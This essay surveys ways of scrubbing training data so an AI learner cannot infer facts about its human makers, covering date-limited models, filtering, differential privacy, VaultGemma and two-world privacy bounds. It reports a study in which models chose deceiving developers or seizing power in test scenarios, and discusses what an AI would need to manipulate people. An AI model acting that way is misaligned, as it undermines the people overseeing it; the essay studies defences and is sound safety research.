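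In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, using a classifier to remove anachronisms. A smaller, earlier version could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as the president who took office in 1933 and name laws from his New Deal. The full model also produced some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that such facts can enter the training data through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

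Their tools caused leaks as well. Software that uses language models to transcribe scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts into old texts. Levine and colleagues also used a current chatbot to grade the model's answers during later training, which led the smaller version to answer in listicles. Anyone who used language models to clean a corpus or grade a learner's answers would face the same problems.

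In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several such models on 1,744 historical events. The table counts an event as recalled if the model gave a correct detail about it that wasn't in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

| Model | Last year of training text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
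| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The very good scores in the last column are misleading because the models that leaked least also had the least knowledge of their own past. TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score means almost nothing, since the model could recall hardly anything. The two models with the most knowledge leaked the most. Luo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with scale.

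The score also depends on how strict the test is. When Luo and colleagues required the correct year as well, Talkie recalled none of the 1,025 later events, though its makers already knew it had learned facts from after 1930. So a model can pass a broad test and still contain leaks that the right question would reveal. Luo and colleagues add that their test can't detect later social values, which might show only in how a model responds.

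The researchers traced two leaks in their own model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogues, which often date a journal by its first issue. A journal founded before 1913 could therefore bring in volumes from decades later.

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, describes an unusually thorough attempt to keep later text out of a corpus of Polish texts up to 1918. Catalogue dates identified none of the 13 scans that came from collections of modern editions. Word lists needed a lot of checking by hand because apparent signs of later text also occurred in texts from the period. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and a loan agreement from 1908 mentioned 1968 because the last payment was due that year. After these checks, between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus was still later text.

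Even the lower figure is about 2.7 million tokens, or 27 times what Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed to catch up on medical prose. But the text that is certainly late is mostly literary translations, including eleven volumes of Proust, which reveal little about the politics of the 1930s. The content of the text a filter misses matters more than the amount. A million stray surnames in a scrubbed corpus could likewise teach a model less about people than one surviving chapter of a psychology textbook.

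Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the cleanest result in *DATEDGPT*. They trained twelve models on web pages, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and sorted the pages by the date a program collected them. A page can't be collected before it is written, so this date rules out later text almost automatically. They measured how well each model predicted text from different years and saw a clear break at its cutoff. Filtering works very well if every document carries a reliable label that doesn't depend on its wording, but no such label separates the parts of a chemistry paper that reveal something about chemists from the parts that don't.

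Date-limited models also have an advantage over a scrubbed learner, because text written before an event can't have been influenced by it. A book from 1913 holds almost no evidence about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whereas people influenced every page of a scientific corpus. The historical models therefore show how direct references get past a filter, but they can't show what a learner would infer from the traces of people that remain after a perfect filter has removed every direct reference.

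### Is humanity like any other subject?

The successful experiments all removed something fairly narrow. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter discarded 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main corpus, leaving the rest usable for training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed discussion of AI systems, and their blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent. A similar filter for information about people would flag nearly every document, so a scrubber would have to edit the documents themselves instead of discarding them, with many more chances to make mistakes.

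The study by Tice and colleagues shows that removing a subject can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In each of several thousand scenarios, models chose between an acceptable action and a bad one, such as deceiving their developers or seizing power. On one set of scenarios, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained without discussion of AI chose it 31 per cent of the time. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate to 9 per cent.

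One of the study's researchers has said that the team doesn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. The researcher mainly worried that models would reason much worse about AI, making them less useful for safety research and advising policymakers. Hubinger had a similar objection to STEM AI.

Filtering seems to be less reliable for tendencies than for facts. Other teams have removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can find and remove, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can be picked up from almost anything. If they are right, scrubbing should work best against detailed facts about people and worst against a general habit of pleasing them,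 which a model could absorb from the way scientists present their case in every paper.

Another reason for caution is that nobody has a test for whether a model suspects that it has makers. Researchers who remove medicine from training data can check the result with medical exams, but a model could have that suspicion without having any skill that an exam would measure. The models were also small by current standards, and most of the tests asked for an immediate answer, so the results may not hold for a larger model that reasons for hours.

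Still, the filtered models had plenty of material for inference. The medical models had read biology, chemistry and millions of sentences with only the medical words cut out, yet the largest did little better on the exams than someone guessing. This counts in favour of scrubbing, because if a model could easily rebuild a subject from related material, these models should have recovered a fair amount of medicine. Most medical knowledge, such as which drug causes which side effect, can't be deduced from general biology. People had to discover it, and a model that hasn't read their findings has to guess.

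Much of what an AI would need to manipulate people may be like this. An AI can't work out from general principles that people trust a confident tone, hate to admit a mistake in front of colleagues, or tend to accept the default option on a form. These facts depend on how humans happened to evolve and which institutions they built, and people learn them from years of dealing with one another. An AI that had worked out its makers' weight and the air they breathe would still have to learn most of this.

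## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it leave unprotected?

The filtered models did badly on medical exams, but that doesn't prove that a larger model, or one asked better questions, would do badly. Privacy researchers had a similar problem after the attacks on hospital records and film ratings. Publishers could delete more columns or make the values less precise, but nobody could predict what the next attacker would know. So the researchers looked for a definition of privacy that would let them prove a release safe against every attacker.

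*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes several simpler privacy rules that fail. One is to answer only questions about large groups. If a hospital followed this rule, someone could ask how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X have it. Subtracting one answer from the other reveals whether Mr X has the trait. The hospital could refuse to answer the second question, but a refusal can also reveal information. If people can ask complicated enough questions, there may be no general procedure for detecting such pairs.

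In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a much stricter standard. He defined disclosure as occurring whenever published statistics let somebody determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could have without the statistics. *How does differential privacy limit disclosure risk* (2024) quotes Dalenius acknowledging that perhaps "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics".

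### Why no useful release meets Dalenius's standard

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) shows how published averages can reveal a secret about one person. In its example, the secret is the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. A database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which tells him little until he knows that average. If the database gives it as 66 inches, the attacker learns that Gross is 64 inches tall. Deleting her record wouldn't help, because the attack works even if she was never in the database.

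The general proof works for almost any secret and any useful release, where "useful" means only that people can learn answers from the release that they couldn't have predicted. Suppose the secret is a diagnosis with the code 1011, and the release lets anyone work out four unpredictable yes-or-no facts, written as 0110. Somebody who has seen the data compares the two strings digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The result, 1101, is the hint. By itself it reveals nothing about the diagnosis, because all sixteen possible diagnoses are equally likely to have produced it. But anyone who also has the release can reverse the comparison and recover 1011.

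Real statistics are partly predictable, so Dwork and Naor use a tool that condenses many answers into a few nearly random digits. For a secret of ten binary digits, the answers need about 50 bits of unpredictability, meaning that even the most likely set of answers has a probability of at most 2^−50. The hint alone then raises an attacker's chance of finding the secret by at most about 0.2 percentage points. A second tool, based on error-correcting codes, covers releases that contain random errors, provided most of the answers are still right, so the result still holds if a publisher blurs the numbers a little.

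The hint is contrived, as Dwork and Naor acknowledge. They prove that damaging outside knowledge always exists, not that any real attacker has it. The proof still rules out the kind of guarantee Dalenius described, because it would have to hold whatever the attacker knew.

Encryption can meet a very similar standard. An eavesdropper learns nothing from an encrypted message because only the intended reader has the key. Published statistics have no key, so an attacker can read them like anyone else. The problem is worse for a scrubbed corpus, because the model meant to use the chemistry is the same one we want to prevent from inferring anything about the chemists.

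### One record more or less

In 2006 Dwork and several colleagues replaced the absolute standard with a relative one. They no longer asked whether a release teaches anything about Terry Gross, but whether it would have been much the same without her record. A computation *M* is *ε-differentially private* if

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

Here *D*₁ and *D*₂ are any two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. *M* turns a dataset into something to publish, and it must use some randomness, such as coin flips. *S* is any set of possible outputs, such as those that would lead an insurer to turn Gross down. Pr is the probability that the output falls in that set, e is about 2.718, and ε (*epsilon*) is a number the publisher chooses. Since the inequality must hold with the two datasets in either order, one record can't multiply or divide the probability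 of any outcome by more than e^ε.

With ε at 0.1, that factor is about 1.105. If the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of turning Gross down when her record is missing, including it can raise that chance to at most 1.105 per cent. The insurer could still turn her down, but taking part would have barely changed her risk.

A survey method from 1965 shows how a computation can satisfy the definition. In *randomized response*, each person who gets an embarrassing question secretly flips a coin. On tails, she tells the truth. On heads, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, gives the proof that this is differentially private. Somebody whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4. Somebody whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. The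 ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. (The two datasets here differ in one person's true answer, a common variant of the definition.)

If you thought there was a 10 per cent chance that your neighbour had cheated on his taxes, and he said "yes", the odds would rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25 per cent chance. He could still plausibly say that the coins had produced his answer.

The table shows the most one record can reveal at several values of epsilon. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* notes that theorists often recommend an epsilon of about 1.

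| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | In bits | Highest a 50 per cent suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.14 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.4 | 73% |
| ln 3 | 3 times | 1.6 | 75% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 2.9 | 88% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 14.4 | 99.995% |

The people running the survey can still estimate what fraction of the population has cheated. If that fraction is *p*, the share who say "yes" should be 1/4 + *p*/2. If 3,000 of 10,000 people say "yes", then *p* is about 10 per cent, with a standard error of roughly one percentage point. The random answers largely cancel out, as the errors added to the 10,000 body masses did.

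### Rare failures, repeated questions and clever attackers

Many practical systems offer a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small number δ (*delta*) to the right-hand side of the inequality. This allows rare outputs that reveal more than epsilon permits. Delta has to be tiny, because a publisher who printed one full record chosen at random from a million would expose somebody every time and still satisfy the inequality with an epsilon of zero and a delta of one in a million.

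Each further release about the same people weakens their privacy protection. Ligett states the basic rule, called *composition*, that the epsilons of the releases add up and so do the deltas. This holds even when somebody chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. If your neighbour answered the tax question ten times with fresh coins, epsilon would be 10 ln 3, and ten answers of "yes" would multiply the odds against him by 3^10, or 59,049. More refined versions give a lower total for many small releases, but no method avoids the problem altogether. As Dwork and Roth put it, overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy.

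In return, the publisher no longer has to guess what an attacker knows. An attacker trying to find out whether Gross's record is in a dataset starts with odds based on what he already knows about her. The release multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the inequality, and that ratio is at most e^ε (leaving delta aside). His outside knowledge affects the starting odds but not that limit. A table that hides each person in a group sets no such limit, which is why the attacker who had seen a patient playing tennis could work out her diagnosis. Dwork and Roth add that with differential privacy, the public film ratings would have been no more use against a subscriber in Netflix's data than against one who wasn't in it.

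More computing power wouldn't help the attacker either, because differential privacy depends on coin flips that nobody can reconstruct from the output. Anything he calculates from the output is subject to the same epsilon and delta, however clever the calculation. Breaking an encrypted message, by contrast, is usually possible in principle but takes too long, so a much faster computer or a better algorithm might do it. Differential privacy protects only some kinds of fact, but its guarantee is very attractive for AI safety because most other safeguards become weaker as the AI becomes more intelligent.

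### Smoking and cancer

Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after researchers analyse a medical dataset and find that smoking causes cancer. The study leaves her worse off, or perhaps better off, since she also joins a programme to help her quit. On this view, even if the study harmed Mary, it did not violate her privacy, because thousands of other patients show the same link and her premiums would have risen whether or not the dataset included her.

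Differential privacy allows such findings by design, because it would be useless for medicine if it hid them. Removing one patient from a large study hardly changes the evidence that smoking causes cancer, so researchers can publish that conclusion after adding very little noise.

This distinction mattered in a dispute over the US census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues tested whether people could still predict voters' race or ethnicity after the Census Bureau added noise to its figures. They applied a standard method, which combines a person's surname with the make-up of their neighbourhood, to about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions appeared as accurate with the noisy data as with the 2010 data, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

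In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), ten specialists, including Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork, Naor and Roth, replied that this was a mistake. They compare the voters to a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that he has a raised risk of cancer, but researchers established the link before he was born, so it can't have come from his records. Likewise, the prediction about a voter uses a general relationship between names, places and ethnicity. If she moves to another neighbourhood, the prediction may change, though her ethnicity hasn't. They argue that treating such inferences as violations would mean defining science as an attack on privacy.

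This is a convincing defence of the census method, because the Bureau has to publish facts about neighbourhoods and had promised only to protect the people who answered. But the same argument counts against using differential privacy for scrubbing. Human reviewers skip appendices, weigh about 70 kilograms and breathe oxygen, and humans made the corpus. These are facts of the same kind as the link between smoking and cancer. None of them depends on any single paper, so a differentially private release can reveal them all.

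The definition does protect an author's surname that appears in only one paper, but a surname is hardly any help in predicting people.

### A thousand related records

It might seem that the guarantee should still limit what the learner can infer from many papers together. It does, but the limit becomes useless very quickly. Take a dataset *D*₀ and remove records one at a time, giving *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on up to *D*ₖ. Each neighbouring pair differs by one record, so

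Pr[*M*(*D*₀) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^2ε Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] ≤ … ≤ e^kε Pr[*M*(*D*ₖ) ∈ *S*]

For a group of *k* records, the bound is e^kε instead of e^ε. If epsilon is 2, the bound is about 55 for two related records, 485 million for ten, and e^2,000, or roughly 10^868, for a thousand. Because no probability can exceed 1, a bound that large limits only outcomes whose probability would have been below 10^−868 without the thousand records.

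With an epsilon of 2, one record can supply up to 2.9 bits of evidence, and four records can supply up to 11.5. About ten bits might be enough to make a learner suspect that it has makers. The records may reveal much less than the maximum, but if so, something other than differential privacy is limiting what they reveal.

Dwork and Naor expected this. They write that the bound may be tolerable for a small group, such as a family worried about what its members' records reveal together, but that it should stop giving meaningful protection to large groups, because the aim is to publish facts about them. Developers could choose a much smaller epsilon, but to protect ten million papers together, epsilon would have to be so small that the trained model would barely depend on the corpus and would learn little chemistry from it.

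### How private training works

Developers can apply differential privacy to training itself, treating the finished model as the published output. In ordinary training, a computer takes a batch of examples and works out, for each one, how to adjust the model's numbers to predict that example better. This list of adjustments is the example's *gradient*. The computer averages the gradients, changes the model slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch.

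Private training adds two operations. *Clipping* shrinks long gradients so that no example can push the model further than a fixed limit. The computer then adds random noise to every number in the total, enough to obscure whether any particular example was there. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

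update = (*c*₁*g*₁ + *c*₂*g*₂ + … + *c*_B*g*_B + σ*Z*) / *B*

Each *g* is one example's gradient, and each *c* is the factor that clips it. *B* is the number of examples in the batch, *Z* is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and σ sets the amount of noise. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* also lists batch selection and accounting among the components. Developers choose each batch at random, so an attacker can't know which steps used a given example, and they track the total privacy loss across all steps.

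The noise is a bigger problem in larger models because clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, while noise is added to every number in it. Wang and colleagues show that the ratio of noise to signal in a layer grows with the square root of its width. Models can still learn when the noise is much larger than the signal, because the signal keeps pointing in similar directions while the noise doesn't. Larger batches also help, since the formula divides the noise by the batch size, *B*.

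### What happened when Google trained a model this way

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model that it had trained with differential privacy from the start. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2, for 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences. The privacy guarantee had an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^−10.

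This guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a whole document or person. A scientific paper of 8,000 tokens would fill about eight sequences, so the bound for the whole paper would be e^16, or almost nine million. Google also included some documents up to seven times and counted each copy of a repeated sequence separately.

Delta weakens the guarantee further for groups. Each link in the chain of datasets adds another delta and multiplies the existing ones by e^ε, which gives a total of δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k related sequences. With VaultGemma's figures, this total exceeds 1 at thirteen related sequences. From there on, the bound is uninformative, because no probability can exceed 1 anyway. A direct analysis of Google's noise would probably give a better bound for small groups, but it couldn't protect a fact that appears in thousands of sequences.

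The model can still learn widespread patterns because each batch is large enough for their combined effect to exceed the noise. Suppose one sequence in a thousand, or about 518 per batch, has some human habit of presentation, and each of these pushes the model in the same direction with a hundredth of the strength that clipping allows. In units of the clipping limit, their combined push is about 5.2, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.61. The habit would stand out clearly in just one of the 100,000 training steps.

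In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say much the same in plain words. They write that if information about a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model essentially doesn't learn it, but if many sequences contain relevant information, "in general VaultGemma will be able to provide that information". The first claim slightly overstates the guarantee, since an epsilon of 2 would allow a single sequence to raise the probability of an answer from 1 per cent to 7.4 per cent. In practice the model probably does better than its guarantee. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of passages from about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some of its training text.

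This protection considerably reduced VaultGemma's performance. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
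| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Sinha and McKenna put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Part of it probably comes from VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 design. Still, the gap is largest on trivia, which depends on facts that may appear in only a few documents.

A scientific corpus would make private training harder. Ten million papers hold perhaps 75 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Google used. With the same batch size and number of steps, each sequence would be used about 170 times as often, so developers would need to add more noise to keep epsilon at 2.

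Nobody seems to have trained a larger model privately from the start since VaultGemma. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used VaultGemma for its privately trained model a year later. Wang and colleagues may have reduced the compute needed to train larger private models. They found a way to choose the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, on a small private model and carry it over to a wider one. They tested this on models up to the GPT-2 family, which is small by current standards. A better private model would also learn more of the facts that many sequences share, so better private training wouldn't help hide humanity from it.

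### Which facts private training removes

Ramesh and colleagues tested how private training affects what a model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, mostly products that didn't exist when GPT-J was first trained. They had it write articles on those topics and checked what share of its claims the real articles supported. The share was 37.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent after private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 16, and 31.6 per cent with an epsilon of 8. The original model, before any fine-tuning, scored 32.9 per cent. So at the stricter privacy setting, the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

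A further experiment varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it at all. At stricter privacy settings, the models didn't learn the facts even at the highest frequencies tested. When a private model hadn't learned a fact, it tended to generate something false in its place.

These results suggest a modest use for private training in scrubbing. A private model has trouble learning isolated facts, such as the stray names that a filter misses, each in a different paper. A surviving textbook chapter is more of a danger, since it could easily fill more than thirteen sequences.

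Differential privacy does not distinguish facts about people from facts about chemistry, so using it would sacrifice a lot of scientific knowledge. A single paper may be the only source for a compound's melting point or the temperature at which a battery catches fire, and a model trained with differential privacy would probably fail to learn either. It would quite easily learn the use of round temperatures and base ten, and the preference for short proofs, because these appear in papers throughout the corpus.

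## Could anyone guarantee that a corpus reveals nothing about humans?

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from one paper, but the facts that scrubbers most need to hide appear across millions of papers, so a guarantee has to cover the whole corpus. The AI safety researcher known online as Davidad proposed a condition of this kind in *Side-channels*, a short 2022 post. He imagined a universe in which atoms obey the Bohr model, a simplified early theory of the atom, and in which octopus-like minds made of organosilicon built the AI. If developers give an AI only inputs that would be just as likely in that universe, he argued, it can't learn particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry.

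Davidad treats the AI as a mathematical function. If the computer works correctly, the function's result depends only on its inputs, and somebody in the octopus universe could be running the same function on the same inputs. The AI then couldn't tell which of the two universes it was in, however intelligent it was. He thinks it could learn at most that whoever runs it has a certain amount of computing power.

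### Two worlds and one ratio

Davidad's post contains no formulas. The following translation is not his, but it seems to capture the idea. Let *x* be the scrubbed corpus, H our world and O the octopus world. The condition is then

Pr(*x* | H) / Pr(*x* | O) = 1

At a ratio of one, reading the corpus leaves the learner's odds of H against O where they were. No real corpus is likely to hit one exactly, so a practical version would allow some slack:

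e^−ε ≤ Pr(*x* | H) / Pr(*x* | O) ≤ e^ε

With an epsilon of 1, the entire corpus could supply at most 1.4 bits of evidence. That limit is very strict, because a single habit could otherwise supply far more. If nine in ten human-like civilisations would write their numbers in base ten, but only one in a hundred octopus-like ones would, then base ten alone would favour a human-like civilisation by a likelihood ratio of 90, or 6.5 bits.

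The formula looks like the one for differential privacy, but there the randomness comes from the program that processes the data. Here it comes from which papers each world's scientists happen to write, so the scrubber need not be random. The two worlds may also differ in every record, whereas differential privacy compares datasets that differ in only one. A publisher can prove differential privacy by analysing its own program, without knowing anything about the data, but proving the two-world bound would require knowing how octopuses do science.

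Even a corpus that satisfies the bound perfectly could convince the learner that somebody made it, because both worlds contain makers. To hide that, developers would need to compare our world with one in which the data arose without a maker. Comparing our world with only one alternative is not enough, because a corpus that is equally likely to come from humans or octopuses might still rule out makers the size of an ant.

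### Privacy definitions for a whole dataset

Privacy researchers have worked on very similar definitions. Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Pufferfish*, describe a framework in which the data's owner lists the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions. Each distribution, θ, stands for one attacker's beliefs about how the data arose. A program *M* satisfies the definition if, for every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂, every θ that leaves both possible, and every output ω,

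Pr(*M*(Data) = ω | *s*₁, θ) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*M*(Data) = ω | *s*₂, θ)

and the same holds with the secrets swapped. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) points out, these probabilities cover the data as well as the program's coin flips.

The pairs let the owner choose quite precisely what to hide. A hospital can stop people from learning whether Bob has cancer or AIDS while letting them learn that he is ill. A scrubber could let the learner know that it has makers but hide their weight by pairing "the makers weigh about 70 kilograms" with "the makers weigh about 7 kilograms". More pairs could hide facts about their senses, memories and habits.

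The distributions are hard to specify because each θ would have to describe how makers of either size would write chemistry papers. Kifer and Machanavajjhala leave this to an expert in the field the data comes from. A hospital can find such an expert, but nobody is an expert in the chemistry papers of other species. They also warn that a definition gives poor protection if it rests on a single set of beliefs or omits reasonable ones.

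The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala published in 2011, rules out avoiding this choice by covering every possible belief. It shows that no method can be very useful and also protect a secret from attackers with arbitrary beliefs. Suppose a learner starts out convinced that its makers are large if a certain compound melts above 100 °C and small otherwise. The compound's melting point then settles the makers' size for that learner, much as Dwork and Naor's contrived hint revealed a diagnosis. For any useful fact and any secret, some possible belief connects the two, so a scrubber guarding against every belief would have to release nothing. Kifer and Machanavajjhala therefore call assumptions "absolutely necessary".

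Even with good assumptions, the guarantee may cover only one release. In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) construct a program that takes a real dataset, in which some secret is either true or false, and generates a fake one in which the opposite holds. The program publishes both, always putting the dataset in which the secret is true first. A reader can't tell which is real and so learns nothing about the secret. But if the program runs again, it generates a new fake, and the reader can identify the real dataset because it appears in both releases. The same problem could arise if two teams scrubbed the same papers and replaced revealing numbers with invented ones. Bai and colleagues prove that for the privacy losses from several releases to add up predictably, the program must also satisfy conditions much like those of differential privacy. A fact that shows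 in every paper would then again be weakly protected, because differential privacy gives weak protection to large groups of records.

*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) applies Pufferfish to facts about a whole dataset or the population behind it. A hospital might want to hide what share of its patients have a disease, even if the national rate is public. A drug company might want to hide how well its drug works in general. Scrubbing is closer to the drug company's problem, because it has to hide facts about the whole population that wrote the papers.

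*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2022) uses a simpler definition, *distribution privacy*, in which the owner names pairs of distributions directly. If the pair is human science and octopus science, and the program is the scrubber, this definition is the two-world bound, with an optional delta that allows for rare failures.

One of their methods adds noise in proportion to how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. Suppose human laboratories work at 22 °C and octopus laboratories at 4 °C. To publish one average working temperature with an epsilon of 1, the scrubber would add noise of typically about 18 degrees. If it published a thousand temperatures, the distances would add up, and each temperature would need noise of about 18,000 degrees. Shifting every temperature in the corpus by the same random amount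 would take far less noise, but the melting point of ice would then reveal the shift.

In Chen and Ohrimenko's experiments, such noise made an attack less accurate and left the data much more useful than group protection under differential privacy did. But they worked with a few summary statistics and could estimate the distributions by sampling real census data. The same method can't estimate the distribution of papers by octopuses, because there are none to sample.

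*Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) proposes the privacy definition that sounds most like scrubbing. It compares a real release with one that somebody could have produced from a "scrubbed" dataset, and counts only the difference as a leak. This makes sense for a hospital, where scrubbing means deleting one patient's record. But every model trained on a scrubbed corpus would satisfy the definition, because anybody with that corpus could have trained the same model. The definition assumes that the scrubbed data is harmless, but developers need to find out whether it is.

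### A limit that survives training

Mutual information measures the leak across many possible worlds. It is the average number of bits by which reading the corpus, *X*, reduces uncertainty about the kind of makers that exist, *W*. It is zero only if the corpus is equally likely in every world considered. If every pair of worlds satisfies the two-world bound, the mutual information is at most ε/ln 2 bits.

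This measure is attractive because of the *data-processing inequality*. *The Telephone Theorem* explains it with the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Information about the original message can't increase at any step. Here, information about the makers passes to the corpus, then to the trained model and its answers. A better training method may preserve more of this information, but it can't add to what the corpus reveals. The inequality applies only if no other information about the makers enters along the way, so it no longer holds once people start asking the model questions or rating its answers.

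Somebody also has to decide which worlds to consider and how likely each one is. Even then, the average leak can be tiny while a few corpora reveal a lot. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely kinds of makers, and one scrubbed corpus in a thousand still contains a page that identifies the right kind, while the rest reveal nothing. The average leak is about a hundredth of a bit, but a learner that gets the corpus with that page learns all ten bits. The post *why agent foundations* suggests designing signals with zero mutual information, and one reader objected that nobody could ever confirm that it was exactly zero.

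The inequality also doesn't account for how much computation an inference takes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games with no data from human games. Standard information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since its strategies follow from the rules and a short training program. But those strategies count as knowledge for any real computer, because finding them takes a great deal of computation.

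Computation taught AlphaZero about the games but gave it no new evidence about who had chosen them, so it doesn't help a learner discover its makers. Limited computing power may even help the scrubber. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks random to any realistic observer who lacks the starting number, so a corpus could contain traces that nobody can extract in practice. Relying on this would be unwise, because the seeds of the elliptic curves also looked random until Claude ran the generator backwards. Finzi and colleagues propose *epiplexity*, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It would be more realistic than mutual information, but it doesn't show whether the structure is about chemistry or the people who study it.

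### Go, falling blocks and chemistry

Davidad's best example of data that meets his condition is self-play in Go, since the same rules would produce the same games in the octopus universe. The choice of Go would reveal a lot to someone who knew human history, but the learner doesn't know any. The relevant ratio depends on the learner's beliefs, and the learner has little reason to think that humans are more likely than octopuses to choose a 19-by-19 board, so Go meets the condition almost fully.

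He also suggests a simulator of Newtonian physics with semi-rigid objects of random shapes, which he expects to be riskier but more useful for engineering. Newton's laws for large objects would probably be just as useful to the octopuses, so most of the remaining evidence about the designers is in the settings they choose. The learner may infer its makers' gravity if everything accelerates downward at 9.8 metres per second squared, but if the designers draw the strength of gravity at random for each scene, it learns only the range they chose.

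The simulator's arithmetic is another possible clue, which readers of Davidad's post argued about with him. Computers usually store numbers in *floating-point* form, with a limited number of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. This causes small rounding errors that depend on the format and on the order in which the computer adds numbers. One reader argued that these errors could show, for example, that the makers' machine had split a sum between eight processor cores.

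Davidad replied that binary numbers and floating-point storage are natural choices for anybody. He would worry slightly more if computers still used ten-digit decimal numbers, as the early computer ENIAC did. He expected at least 10 per cent of alien computers to share even the fairly obscure special format for storing numbers very close to zero. The reader answered that every such design decision reveals a few more bits of information, and listed the size of the exponent, the existence of a negative zero and the codes for infinity and undefined results.

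By Davidad's estimate, the obscure feature could supply up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of evidence, and ten independent features like it could supply up to 33. So the reader seems right that the evidence could break a strict two-world bound. But it is mainly evidence about computers. A learner might infer from it that a machine had produced its data, which suggests that someone made the machine, but it would reveal very little about the makers' bodies or minds. Developers could also remove much of this evidence by rounding the simulator's results to fewer digits.

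A chemistry corpus fails the test badly. Atoms that obeyed the Bohr model would have a different chemistry, so accurate melting points would soon rule out Davidad's octopus universe. Ruling it out this way isn't a leak about humans, because developers want the learner to know real chemistry. They would have to replace the octopus universe with a world that has our physics but different makers. The choice of compounds would still fail that test, although the melting points would pass.

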